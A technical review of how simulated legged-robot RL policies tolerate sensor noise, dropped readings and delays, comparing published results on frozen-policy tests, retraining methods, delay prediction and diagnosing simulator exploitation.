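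In *Learning Perceptual Locomotion on Uneven Terrains using Sparse Visual Observations*, Acero, Yuan and Li (2021) trained a policy for a simulated ANYmal quadruped without noise. The policy received joint and body readings, as well as distances along 11 rays spread from straight down to 60 degrees forward. They then froze the policy and added Gaussian noise to the distances while the robot climbed and descended stairs with steps of 10 to 20 centimetres. They ran 60 trials at each noise level, with a commanded speed of 0.6 m/s.

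| Noise in each distance (σ) | Success rate | Squared error in forward speed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 100% | 0.81 |
| 3 cm | 100% | 0.91 |
| 7 cm | 100% | 1.28 |
| 11 cm | 73% | 1.45 |
| 15 cm | 52% | 2.50 |

The half-loss level for success is about 15 centimetres, close to the height of a typical step. Because the rays point downwards at an angle, a 7-centimetre error in distance produces an error of between 3.5 and 7 centimetres in the height of the ground. Acero and colleagues describe performance as unaffected up to 7 centimetres, which is true of the success rate but not of how accurately the robot followed its commanded speed. Sixty successes in 60 trials are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%.

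Training noise cannot explain this tolerance. Acero and colleagues suggest that the robot's rocking made the distances fluctuate during training, but they did not test this. They also note that, unlike the added noise, such fluctuations are related to one another and to the robot's posture. Another possible reason is that the noise affected only the rays, so the policy still had exact readings of the robot's joints, tilt and velocity to use for balance.

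The same policy was very sensitive to rays stuck at the sensor's minimum distance of 10 centimetres. The robot failed on every terrain when the researchers set any of the seven nearest rays, which cover roughly the first 36 centimetres of flat ground ahead, to this value. Setting any one of the four farthest rays to it changed the success rate by less than 5%, although setting all four reduced the rate to between 40% and 55% on stairs. For a ray pointing straight down from a height of 50 centimetres, a reading of 10 centimetres indicates a surface 40 centimetres above the floor, twice the height of the tallest step in training. The policy had no memory, so it could not compare the false reading with earlier ones.

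In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate system on a newer ANYmal. A neural network estimates ground height, and the uncertainty of each estimate, from depth-camera points. A program combines these estimates into a map as the robot moves, and the policy receives the map instead of the camera points. The policy's training already included 15% missing points, 2% false points, noise in the other readings and actuation delays of up to 20 milliseconds.

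In the frozen-policy test, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues removed or falsified more points than in training. The success rate did not drop and sometimes rose slightly. They suggest that missing points left more of the map uncertain, which made the policy more cautious. The map also keeps earlier camera measurements of the ground, so a point missing from one frame may do no harm.

Switching off the upper front camera was a harder test. The robot still did well on most terrains but struggled where it had to climb high obstacles. Neighbouring points and later frames can fill the gaps left by random missing points, but a missing camera can hide the same part of an obstacle throughout the approach. Performance with 30% of points missing at random would therefore not predict performance with 30% of the view missing in one block.

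### Noise beyond the training level

If a policy was trained with noise, testing the frozen policy at the same noise level mainly checks that training worked. Testing at higher levels shows how far its tolerance extends. *Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared five humanoid controllers at 0%, 50%, 100% and 200% noise, scoring each by the average difficulty of the terrain the robot could cross.

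| Controller | 0% | 50% | 100% | 200% | Score kept at 200% | Half-loss level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 8.29 | 7.85 | 7.21 | 6.52 | 79% | Above 200% |
| Without the world model | 7.79 | 6.23 | 5.22 | 3.99 | 51% | Above 200% |
| Without imitation of a teacher | 6.50 | 5.10 | 4.03 | 3.10 | 48% | 184% |
| PPO with terrain readings and memory | 5.94 | 4.26 | 3.15 | 2.32 | 39% | 122% |
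| Transformer without terrain readings | 3.60 | 2.92 | 2.14 | 1.45 | 40% | 149% |

The full controller adds two things to ordinary reinforcement learning. It learns to imitate a teacher policy that received exact readings, and it has a world model, here a network that compresses a history of noisy readings into a short code. The world model is trained so that a second network can reconstruct the true state from this code.

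Removing the world model lowered the score by only 6% without noise but by 39% at the highest noise level. The version without it was also trained on noisy readings, so exposure to noise was not enough to produce the full controller's tolerance. The PPO controller had memory and still lost more than half its score, so memory alone was not enough either. The drop in the transformer's score shows that the noise degraded readings of the robot's body as well as of the terrain.

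Sun and colleagues report in one passage that the full controller kept 74.3% of its score and in another that it kept 72.9%, but the values in their table give 79%. The noise levels are also hard to convert into physical units because the paper gives them as percentages and defines these only as relative intensity. The training settings list joint velocity noise of ±1.5 radians per second, which suggests an added error, but they label the operation as scaling, which would multiply the reading by a random factor.

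In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2016) found a steeper decline when noise exceeded the training level. Their robot, SUPERball, consists of six rods held together by 24 cables, and it rolls when motors shorten some of the cables. At the 10% noise level used in training, the simulator added Gaussian errors scaled to each sensor's range. It also replaced 10% of observations with the previous one, producing what this report calls stuck readings. One policy received 36 readings, including motor positions and the rods' orientations, while the other received only 12 accelerometer readings. The table gives the average distance rolled in five simulated one-minute trials.

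| Noise level | 36 readings | 12 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.3 m | 25.8 m |
| 10% (training level) | 25.3 m | 24.1 m |
| 20% | 8.7 m | 18.1 m |

The policy with more readings was slightly better up to the noise level used in training and much worse beyond it. The extra readings may have given the noise more ways to reach the motors. At 20%, its distance varied between trials by 7.0 metres around an average of 8.7, against 0.4 metres for the policy with 12 readings. The test raised the Gaussian noise and the dropped readings together, so it cannot show which caused the decline.

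A hand-designed controller without sensors rolled the robot 10.3 metres, farther than the 36-reading policy did at the highest noise level. The researchers also averaged a learned policy's commands and replayed them without feedback. In simulation, the replay moved the robot 25.1 metres under normal conditions but only 1.1 metres when the robot was heavier, compared with 12.5 metres for the 36-reading policy on the heavier robot. On the physical SUPERball, the replay produced no useful motion, while the policy with 12 readings rolled the robot between 8 and 12 metres in each of three trials. On the elastic quadruped, by contrast, the controller without feedback did better. Friction in SUPERball's cables kept its motors from reaching their positions on schedule, and only the policy with feedback could hold a command for longer.

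### Policies with more predictable motion

Judging by the oscillators, a learned policy might tolerate noise better if its motion were more regular. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adding total correlation to SAC as a second objective. Total correlation measures how much shorter the description of a whole run is when it covers all the states and actions together instead of one at a time. A steady, repeating gait has a high total correlation, so the extra objective favours predictable motion while still allowing the policy to react to its observations.

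One study trained 20 policies per method on each of eight simulated tasks, froze them, and added Gaussian noise with σ from 0.02 to 0.1 to their observations. Each policy ran for 30 episodes. The study's new method had the highest average score across the tasks at these noise levels. However, it also scored higher without noise on several tasks, for example 933 against SAC's 683 in Hopper Stand, so its higher score with noise doesn't necessarily mean that noise reduced its performance less.

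You et al. acknowledge that it is hard to compare the robustness of policies with different noise-free scores. They therefore looked separately at Walker Stand, where the new method and SAC scored almost the same without noise (983 and 985). The new method scored higher under strong observation noise, which is clearer evidence that it tolerates noise better. It had no advantage under observation noise in Cheetah Run, and its results on eight robot-arm tasks were similar to those of the other methods. Predictable motion therefore seems to help only on some tasks.

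### What separates fragile policies from tolerant ones

The most obvious difference between policies is the noise they were trained with, and how hard a test is depends on it. SAC stopped relying on one channel when trained with only moderate noise on it. SUPERball's 36-reading policy kept 93% of its noise-free distance at its training noise level but only 32% at twice that level. Liu and colleagues' obstacle-crossing quadruped was trained with joint velocity errors of up to 0.05 radians per second, and the map-based ANYmal policy with errors of up to 1.5. A test with errors of up to 0.5 would be ten times the first policy's training range and a third of the second's. Reports should therefore give each noise level both in physical units and as a multiple of the training noise.

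Training a policy with one fault may also help it handle another. *La-JEPA* (2026) trained robot-arm policies with camera images sometimes withheld. Policies that could lose either camera during training succeeded in 67.1% of tests with sensor noise, compared with 42.0% for policies that could lose only the wrist camera. A policy that cannot rely on either camera always being available has to learn to use both, which could make it less sensitive to errors in either.

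The stair-climbing policy shows that a policy can tolerate noise without such training, at least when the noise doesn't affect the readings used for balance. An error in the terrain readings can misplace a foot, but the policy can still use accurate joint and velocity readings to correct the body's motion. An error in those readings can produce a wrong correction at every step. None of these studies applied the same relative noise first to a policy's terrain readings and then to the same policy's balance readings, so it is unknown how much more harmful noise in the balance readings is.

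The form of the fault matters too. A ray fixed at 10 centimetres acts like a bias, which does not average out as random noise does. The map-based ANYmal system handles missing information better because it marks the affected ground as uncertain instead of reporting a false height. Replacing a missing reading with zero does not tell the policy that the reading is missing. A fair test of a lost sensor should reproduce what the robot's software would send, including any flag that marks the reading as invalid.

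## Retraining under noise and delay to see what can be recovered

Retraining is the control experiment for a frozen-policy test. If a new policy trained under the same noise or delay recovers most of the return, the task was still possible, and the frozen policy collapsed because of how it had learned the task. How much of the return retraining recovers depends heavily on whether the training algorithm accounts for the delay.

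### Designing the control experiment

A full comparison trains one set of policies without the fault and one set with it, then tests both sets in both conditions.

| | Tested without the fault | Tested with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the fault | Nominal return | Frozen-policy result |
| Trained with the fault | Cost of adapting to the fault | Recovered return |

After retraining a policy with a sensor or actuation delay, experimenters often don't test it with the delay removed. If the policy scores 90% with a 40-millisecond delay but only 50% without one, it has adapted to that particular delay and may do badly on a robot whose delay is shorter than expected.

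Retraining often adds new inputs as well, such as the action history or several past readings. The experimenter should then also retrain a policy with the original inputs, to separate the effect of the new inputs from the effect of retraining. A delayed task usually takes longer to learn, and if the return is still rising when training stops, the result understates what the policy could achieve. A failed retraining run is more informative if the same algorithm succeeds at a shorter delay, because this rules out an error in the code.

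### Retrained policies in the Real-World RL suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies with two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged robot, a quadruped and a humanoid walk. They varied one fault at a time. Sensor delay and actuation latency ranged from 0 to 20 control steps, and Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of up to 2.3. Dropped and stuck readings began with a probability of up to 0.7 and lasted up to 50 steps.

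Each policy trained under the fault for 30,000 episodes, and its score is the average return over the last 100. Every point on a delay curve therefore comes from a different set of policies, though readers can easily mistake the resulting curves for frozen-policy results. The paper's frozen-policy test changes body dimensions, joint damping and friction, not noise or delay.

Performance fell as sensor delay or actuation latency increased. Delaying only the reward did much less harm, and most tasks tolerated reward delays of several dozen steps. A late reward makes learning harder, but the policy still chooses its actions from current readings. The quadruped tolerated repeated actions better than the cart-pole and the walker, although it has far more joints to control. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its stability. Their explanation agrees with the linear theory, in which a body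 that falls more slowly allows more delay.

They also combined the faults at three levels. The table gives D4PG's average returns. The total delay is the sum of sensor delay and actuation latency.

| Level | Total delay | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0 steps | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 6 steps | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 12 steps | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
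| Hard | 18 steps | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The easy level uses settings at which the algorithms came close to their best performance when facing each fault alone. The large loss from combining the faults could occur even if they did not reinforce one another. The easy level has nine changes, including delayed rewards, varied body dimensions and ten meaningless extra inputs. If each change alone left 93% of the return and their effects were independent, all nine would leave 52%, about what the walker kept. The humanoid kept only 11%. If the effects were independent, each change would have to reduce the return by 22% on its own, so some of the humanoid's faults probably did reinforce one another.

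These results understate what is possible. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the algorithms naive learners that were not designed for such conditions. They chose the training settings on the tasks without faults and gave the policies no action history. A low score could therefore mean that the policy lacked information, that training failed or that the task was impossible.

### How much of the collapse is a training failure

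Wang and colleagues separated the first two explanations. They trained policies with fixed sensor delays on Ant, Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, eight times per setting, and expressed each score as a percentage of ordinary SAC's score without delay.

Ordinary SAC fails partly because delay corrupts its training data. Suppose observations arrive one step late. At step t the policy reads the old state s(t−1) and issues action a(t), and at the next step it reads s(t). SAC records that a(t) changed the state from s(t−1) to s(t), but the previous action, a(t−1), caused that change. The critic, which estimates future reward, therefore learns from state changes paired with the wrong actions.

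The missing action also makes the task appear to change during training. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show this by writing out the probability of the next state for a policy that acts on a reading one step old:

P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) × P(s(t) | s(t−1), a(t−1)) × π(a(t−1) | s(t−2)).

The first two factors describe the physics and stay the same. The last is the policy's probability of having chosen the previous action, which changes whenever training changes the policy. So the same reading and action can lead to different results early and late in training, even in a deterministic simulator.

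Wang and colleagues corrected the critic's data once the delayed readings had arrived, matching each action with the state the robot was in when the policy issued it. The critic can learn from information that arrives too late for the policy because the robot doesn't use the critic while walking. In one version the policy still received only the delayed state, and in another it also received the actions issued since that state.

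| Fixed delay | Ordinary SAC | Action history only | Corrected critic only | Corrected critic and action history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 40% | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 steps | 21% | 64% | 85% | 93% |
| 4 steps | 5% | 51% | 74% | 78% |
| 8 steps | −1% | 38% | 47% | 85% |
| 12 steps | −1% | 27% | 32% | 65% |

The paper's text and table give different inputs for the "action history only" column. The text mentions only the delayed state, which would make the method identical to ordinary SAC. The table lists the action history as an input to both the policy and the critic, which is more plausible.

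With a one-step delay, ordinary SAC lost about 60 percentage points, and correcting the critic's data restored about 53 of them. The policy's inputs, the robots and the delay were the same in both cases, so good policies that used only the delayed reading existed, and ordinary SAC had failed to find them. Most of the loss therefore came from training, not from the task becoming impossible or the policy lacking information.

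Adding the action history helps more at longer delays. With a delay of eight steps, the corrected critic alone reached 47%, and adding the action history raised this to 85%. The standard errors are mostly around 10 points, so the apparent improvement from 78% at four steps to 85% at eight is probably chance.

Two other experiments point to training as a major cause. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, found that ordinary SAC performed almost at random on their simplest task when commands took effect one step late, while SAC with the action history learned the task. Wang and colleagues also examined VRM, an algorithm that uses a recurrent network to predict the next observation. With a delay of four steps, its prediction loss was no worse than without delay, but its score fell from 91% to 32%, so poor prediction is unlikely to be the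 cause of its failure.

### Why action history works and why it becomes a burden

The action history restores the Markov property because it supplies exactly what a late reading lacks. For a delay of d steps, the combined state is

z(t) = ( s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1) ).

When the policy issues a(t), the next combined state, z(t+1), contains the next delayed reading, s(t−d+1), and the list of actions with the oldest removed and a(t) added. That reading depends only on s(t−d) and a(t−d), which are both in z(t). The probabilities of z(t+1) therefore depend only on z(t) and a(t), so an algorithm designed for a Markov decision process can be used again.

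Wang and colleagues point out that older states would add no information to z(t), because the latest available state already summarises everything before it. Past readings stacked without the actions may still reveal some of those actions, since the policy calculated them from the readings, but the network then has to learn to reconstruct information that the computer already has.

The drawback is that including past actions makes the input much larger. Walker2D's observation has 17 numbers and its action has six, so a history of 25 actions adds 150 inputs. In a task with only three possible actions, each state could be paired with about 850 billion different 25-action histories. A neural network does not need to train on all of them, but it has to learn which differences between them matter.

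Wang and colleagues measured this burden by changing the number of past actions given to the policy.

| Past actions given | No delay | 1-step delay | 4-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% | 48% |
| 1 | 105% | 100% | 78% |
| 2 | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | 87% | 82% | 80% |
| 8 | 68% | 73% | 59% |
| 12 | 63% | 61% | 55% |

Adding twelve past actions to the input reduced the score by about a third even when there was no delay. The loss must come from learning with the extra inputs, since the task had not changed. With a four-step delay, two past actions did about as well as the four that the theory requires, but the errors are large. The configuration with no past actions scored 48% here and 74% in the main experiment, although it should be the same method.

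Extra inputs sometimes do less harm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added up to 100 random numbers to the observation, and their policies still reached the best performance on every task except the humanoid. They trained for 30,000 episodes, or about 30 million steps if each episode had the usual 1,000. Wang and colleagues' main experiment used 2 million steps. The longer training may have let the networks learn to ignore the useless inputs. Past actions are also harder to ignore than random numbers because they are correlated with the robot's motion.

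Wu, Zhan and colleagues tested a fixed delay of 25 steps in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (2024). Their method, AD-SAC, gives the policy the full action history but trains it with a critic learned on an easier version of the task with a shorter delay. They set the shorter delay to zero in these deterministic tasks, which makes the method close to Wang and colleagues' correction. The percentages are relative to SAC without delay, after a million training steps.

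| Task | SAC with action history | AD-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7% | 66% |
| Half Cheetah | 4% | 71% |
| Hopper | 13% | 86% |
| Humanoid | 5% | 25% |
| Walker2D | 12% | 72% |

SAC lost at least 87% of the return on each of these tasks, even though the action history in principle contained all the information it needed. It kept 96% on Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task. Poor performance after retraining with an action history is therefore weak evidence that walking under the delay is impossible.

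In tasks with random disturbances, Wu and colleagues sometimes got better results when they trained the critic with an auxiliary delay of a few steps instead of no delay. An undelayed critic's input reflects disturbances that occurred after the policy's last reading, so its estimates can depend on information that the policy lacks. The best auxiliary delay varied irregularly between tasks.

### Predicting the present state over long delays

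A prediction network avoids the long input by estimating the present state from the old reading and the actions since then. The policy can then treat the estimate as a current reading. Wang and colleagues found that predictors helped with fixed delays. With a delay of 12 steps, a policy that acted on the predicted state scored 73%, compared with 65% for one that received the action history directly. Giving the policy the predictor's internal representation instead of the predicted state made almost no difference.

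Many predictors work one step at a time, feeding each estimate into the next prediction, so their errors accumulate. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) bounds the accumulated error over d steps by

ε × (1 − L^d) / (1 − L),

where ε is the largest error of a single prediction and L is the most by which one step can magnify a difference between two states. If L is 1.1, the bound is about 11 times the single-step error for a delay of 8 steps and 201 times for 32 steps. The paper's own method, DFBT, uses a transformer to predict all the missing states at once. Its theoretical advantage depends on the direct prediction error staying below the accumulated one. The paper's measurements support this, but its theory does not guarantee it.

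The table gives Walker2D results relative to SAC without delay. BPQL is an earlier method that uses an action history and an undelayed critic, and DATS predicts one step at a time.

| Method | 8 steps (64 ms) | 32 steps (256 ms) | 128 steps (1,024 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with action history | 44% | 10% | 6% |
| BPQL | 107% | 37% | 7% |
| AD-SAC | 97% | 16% | 8% |
| DATS | 13% | 2% | 2% |
| DFBT | 99% | 64% | 40% |

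Only DATS and DFBT had the same training data in this comparison. Both trained their predictors on undelayed runs, some by expert policies, whereas the other three methods learned only from delayed experience. When DFBT instead trained its predictor during the delayed training, its 32-step score on Walker2D fell from 64% to 9%. The high scores therefore show what is possible with a good predictor, but they do not show how well an algorithm can learn from delayed experience alone.

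Scores from different papers are even less comparable. On Half Cheetah, BPQL kept 87% with a delay of 25 steps in Wu and colleagues' experiment but only 40% with a delay of 8 steps in the DFBT paper. The longer delay can't have made the task easier, so other differences between the experiments must explain the gap.

With a delay of 128 steps, or 6.4 seconds, DFBT still kept 41% of the return in Half Cheetah. This is possible because the simulator is deterministic, so nothing unexpected happens during the delay. When the researchers disturbed the actions with a probability of only 0.001, the scores fell from 41% to 35% on Half Cheetah and from 40% to 30% on Walker2D. A physical robot has slipping feet, uneven ground and imperfect motors, so recovery under a very long simulated delay is weak evidence that a robot could tolerate one.

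Computing predictions also takes time. In the same paper, one step-by-step method needed 26.5 milliseconds to predict across 128 steps, which is more than three control steps in Walker2D, while DFBT needed about 4 milliseconds. A simulator that pauses during this computation leaves out the delay that prediction adds.

Anokin and colleagues address the delay caused by the policy's own network. They run its layers in parallel, so each layer starts on new data while later layers process older data. This produces actions more often, but each reading must still pass through every layer before it affects the action. They add shortcuts that carry recent readings past some of the layers, along with the action history. The action then depends on a quick, rough analysis of the latest reading and a slower, more thorough one of older readings. In many of their tasks, this performed about as well as a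 network that took no time, provided each layer was fast.

### Random and unobserved delays

A varying delay makes prediction harder because it is unclear how many of the policy's past actions have already affected the reading. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, varying delays averaged about half their maximum. Policies with the action history and the corrected critic coped well, scoring 84% with varying delays of up to eight steps and 78% with a fixed delay of four. Predicting the present state worked less well, scoring 58% with varying delays of up to 12 steps and 73% with a fixed delay of 12, although the varying delay was shorter on average.

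The DFBT paper used delays drawn uniformly between one step and a maximum, which were much harder than fixed delays for methods with an action history. On Hopper, BPQL kept 87% with a fixed delay of eight steps but only 20% with delays between one and eight, and AD-SAC fell from 95% to 18%. If the simulator drew each delay independently, the age of the reading could jump by several steps at once, which Wang and colleagues' buffer does not allow. Tests described as using "random delay" therefore vary widely in difficulty.

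Ramstedt and colleagues give the policy the delays as extra inputs. Each observation contains the latest reading, its age, the delay of the action that produced it, and enough past actions to cover the longest total delay. Their algorithm, DCAC, also uses the delays in training. An action cannot affect a reading until the total delay has passed, so DCAC can replace the later actions in a short recorded sequence with those the current policy would choose. Those replacements would not have changed the recorded readings, so old data can be used as if the current policy had collected it.

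The researchers tested DCAC with delays recorded over Wi-Fi between a computer and a flying robot. A few delays lasted up to a second, but newer packets almost always overtook any packet delayed by more than 80 milliseconds. DCAC clearly outperformed SAC given the same inputs. No method learned Ant, and only DCAC made good progress on Half Cheetah. The way the researchers converted delays to steps may explain part of this difficulty. They rounded the delays to steps of 20 milliseconds, so a 40-millisecond delay became two steps. If the tasks kept their default step lengths, two steps lasted 16 milliseconds in Walker2D but 100 milliseconds in Ant and Half Cheetah.

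### When noise and delay occur together

Motor noise limits what the action history can recover, because the commands no longer determine exactly what happened. Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to every action and trained policies with the action history and the corrected critic. At a delay of 12 steps, these policies kept 44% of their own no-delay score, compared with 64% without motor noise. They had half as much training as those in the main experiment, so noise may not account for the whole difference. The predictor's score fell much further, from 73% to 10% with a single step of delay.

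A percentage of the undelayed score can also hide a failure. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added random disturbances to the state and reported that, at the strongest level, their method kept 98% of its undelayed score with a delay of 12 steps. But the disturbances had already reduced that undelayed score to 11% of the normal level, so the delay had little performance left to reduce. Results for combined faults should include the score relative to the unmodified simulator.

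A policy can average past readings to reduce noise, but this does not help with pure delay. Suppose a Walker2D policy receives the last four readings of a joint angle, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. Their average has half the error, but it describes the joint's position 12 milliseconds ago. Fitting a straight line through the four readings and using its value at the newest one removes this lag if the joint is turning steadily, but leaves an error of 0.84σ. With ten readings the error falls to 0.59σ, provided that the joint keeps a steady speed for 72 milliseconds. Velocity estimates benefit more, since the slope of a line fitted to four readings has less than a third of the error of a velocity calculated from the last two.

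Stacked readings and stacked actions serve different purposes, so a retraining test with both noise and delay should give the policy both. The test should also include a policy given only the latest reading, to show how much of the recovery depends on memory.

### Training one policy for a range of conditions

All of these experiments train a separate policy for each delay or range of delays, but a robot needs one policy that works across whatever conditions it meets. The usual way to train one is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new noise levels, offsets and delays during training, so that training optimises the policy's average performance across them.

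The one-variable system used earlier to calculate delay margins shows how much using one gain for all three delays raises the average error. The table compares the best gain for each delay with a gain of 26, which gives the lowest average error of any single gain if the three delays are equally common.

| Delay | Best gain for this delay | Squared error with that gain | Squared error with a gain of 26 |
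|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ms | 62 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| 24 ms | 32 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 35 ms | 22 | 0.077 | 0.079 |

The compromise is nearly as good as the specialised gain at the two longer delays but has about 60% more error at the shortest. A gain of 62 would be unstable at 35 milliseconds, so averaging over the delays leads to a lower gain. Widening the training range to include rare, very long delays would lower the gain further and make the controller worse in ordinary conditions. The range should therefore be based on delays measured on the robot, with a modest allowance for error.

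A policy with memory can avoid part of this compromise by estimating the delay from its recent actions and the readings that followed, but only if the delay stays roughly constant for a while. The policy has time to do this when the simulator draws one delay per episode, but it must act cautiously throughout when the simulator draws a new delay at every step. Real robots usually have both kinds of variation, so a realistic simulation draws an average delay for each episode and adds jitter around it.

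During training, camera images need a random delay separate from that of the joint readings. Otherwise the policy can learn to rely on images and joint readings describing the same moment. The range of delays for joint readings should stay short so that the policy does not learn to balance using readings as old as its images.

Randomising the timing during training may not be enough. Sandha, Garcia and colleagues (2020) found in *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* that policies trained this way still performed worse as the delay varied. The policies were more robust when the timing was added to their observations, which is consistent with Ramstedt and colleagues' use of measured delays.

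### Holding out some faults for the final test

A policy can learn the noise model used in training instead of a general tolerance of bad readings. For example, if every dropped reading in training becomes an exact zero, the policy may learn that zero means "ignore this sensor" and then fail on a robot whose driver repeats the last value when a reading is dropped. Testing the policy with new random draws from the same noise model would not reveal this problem. Most of the results above have this limitation because the researchers trained and tested their policies under the same kind of fault.

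The experimenter should therefore decide before training which faults to keep for the final test. A plan for Walker2D might look like this:

| Fault | Used in training | Kept for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | White noise of varying size | Time-correlated noise of the same size |
| Offset | Constant bias in the joint angles | Slow drift in the torso's tilt |
| Missing data | Single readings that drop to zero | All readings stuck at once for several steps |
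| Delay | Constant within an episode, up to 24 ms | Recorded delays of up to 35 ms, in their original order |

The recorded delays change both the length and the pattern of the delay. A separate test with a constant 35-millisecond delay shows which change causes a failure. The experimenter should also choose training settings using different faults from those held out for the final test. Otherwise, repeated adjustments will gradually fit the policy to the held-out faults as well.

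The final test should include the policies trained without any faults. Suppose they score 30% on the held-out faults, while the retrained policies score 85% on the faults used in training and 35% on the held-out ones. Retraining has then improved the policies' handling of the training faults but barely improved their general tolerance. If the retrained policies scored 70% on the held-out faults instead, that would show that much of the improvement carries over to new faults.

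## Telling exploitation of the simulator from ordinary fragility

A policy exploits the simulator if two conditions hold: it relies on exact, immediate state that no physical robot provides, and a policy with realistic readings could not achieve as high a return. Testing a frozen policy under noise or delay gives evidence only about the first condition, so a collapse does not by itself show exploitation.

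Retraining gives evidence about the second. Let N be the policy's nominal return, F its return under the fault, and R the best return of any policy trained under the fault. The loss then splits into two pieces:

N − F = (N − R) + (R − F).

If a policy's return is N = 5,000 with exact, timely readings and F = 600 under noise or delay, it loses 4,400. If a policy retrained under the same conditions reaches R = 4,000, then R − F = 3,400 of that loss is due to the original policy, because another policy avoids it with the same readings. At most N − R = 1,000 of the original return required exact readings. Retraining may miss the best policy, in which case R is too low and N − R too high. Even when N − R is correct, not all of it is exploitation, because a robot with late feedback has to move more cautiously whatever its controller.

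### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the four explanations of a collapse to six checks. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Check | Simulator exploitation | Ordinary fragility | Failed training | Physical impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain under the fault | Return recovers only in part, with a different gait | Return mostly recovers | Recovery depends on the algorithm, inputs or training time | No method recovers |
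| Compare with the calculated delay margin | Failure well below the policy's margin | Failure close to the policy's margin | Retrained policies fail although the theory leaves room | The delay exceeds the limit for every controller |
| Corrupt or remove one reading at a time | Large loss from readings that robots lack, or from errors smaller than any sensor's | Large loss from readings that balance requires | Losses differ between training runs | Every policy fails without the reading |
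| Replay recorded actions without feedback | Contact tricks may survive, but tricks that need exact state fail | Replay may outlast the policy under delay, because late corrections do harm | – | – |
| Change the physics, keep exact readings | Large loss | Small loss | – | – |
| Inspect the actions | Rapid switching or impossible commands even without the fault | Oscillation appears or grows with the delay | Switching where the best action is smooth | Actions at their limits while the robot still falls |

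No single row of the table is enough to distinguish exploitation from fragility. A retrained policy can recover the return by exploiting the simulator in a different way, and a weak algorithm can make a feasible task look impossible, as in Wang and colleagues' delay experiments.

The margin check requires a linear approximation of the policy. The experimenter holds the walker in one posture, measures how much each torque changes when each reading changes slightly, and uses those slopes as gains. Steep slopes give a short margin, as the gain of 50 did in the one-variable example. The approximation leaves out foot impacts, and it fails for a policy that jumps between full positive and full negative torque, because its slope is almost zero at the limits and extremely steep between them.

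### Which readings locomotion needs

A large drop in performance from corrupting one reading means little unless the experimenter knows whether the task requires that reading. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) investigated which readings a simulated A1 quadruped needs. They trained policies on nine kinds of reading, totalling 64 numbers, to trot, bound and get up after a fall. They then ranked the readings by their influence on the actions using integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the output responds as an input moves from zero to its actual value.

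Joint positions, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the influence on the actions. Foot contacts, foot positions, joint velocities, joint torques and the body's position made up the rest. A reading's influence on the actions may not match its importance for the return, so Yu and colleagues also trained new policies on subsets of the readings.

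| Skill | Score with only the key readings, relative to all readings | Forward speed with only the other readings, relative to all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | 94.7% | Not applicable |
| Trotting | 99.1% | 11.7% |
| Bounding | 93.7% | 5.9% |

The key readings differed slightly between skills, and getting up needed only joint positions and the direction of gravity. The policies given only key readings also started their training episodes from hand-picked poses, which may have helped them. The trotting and bounding policies also received a clock signal for the gait, which had more influence than any single kind of sensor reading.

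These results help with the third row of the table. Failure under noise in body tilt or joint position points to ordinary fragility, because most walking policies need those readings. Failure when noise affects only the simulated contact forces gives more reason to suspect exploitation, because the A1 trotted about as well without them. Body velocity falls in between. It is a key reading, but a legged robot usually has to estimate it from other sensors, so a policy that reasonably uses it may still depend on more accuracy than the robot can supply.

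Yu and colleagues also tested policies with Gaussian noise at twice the level measured on real robots, including 0.02 radians in joint position and 0.4 radians per second in the body's angular velocity. The robot completed its tasks, but as in the Valkyrie experiment, a 10 Hz filter smoothed the readings first, so the filter may be partly responsible for the result.

### Replay and chaotic motion

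In a deterministic simulator, replaying recorded actions from the recorded starting state reproduces the original run exactly, so it can't show whether the gait needs feedback. The experimenter can instead shift the starting posture slightly, then compare replaying the actions with running the policy from that posture. If the robot stays up only when the policy is running, the gait needs feedback. This is normal, and Yu and colleagues found that feedback helped their simulated robot correct its movements. A gait that works without feedback, as with Raffin and colleagues' oscillators, can't depend on exact sensor readings, but it may still depend on errors in how the simulator models contact.

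Some policies amplify even a tiny shift. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby runs separate:

λ = (1/t) ln( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| ),

where δ is the difference between the two states, initially very small. A negative exponent means that the runs converge. A positive one means that they separate exponentially, and the motion is chaotic if they nevertheless stay within a bounded region.

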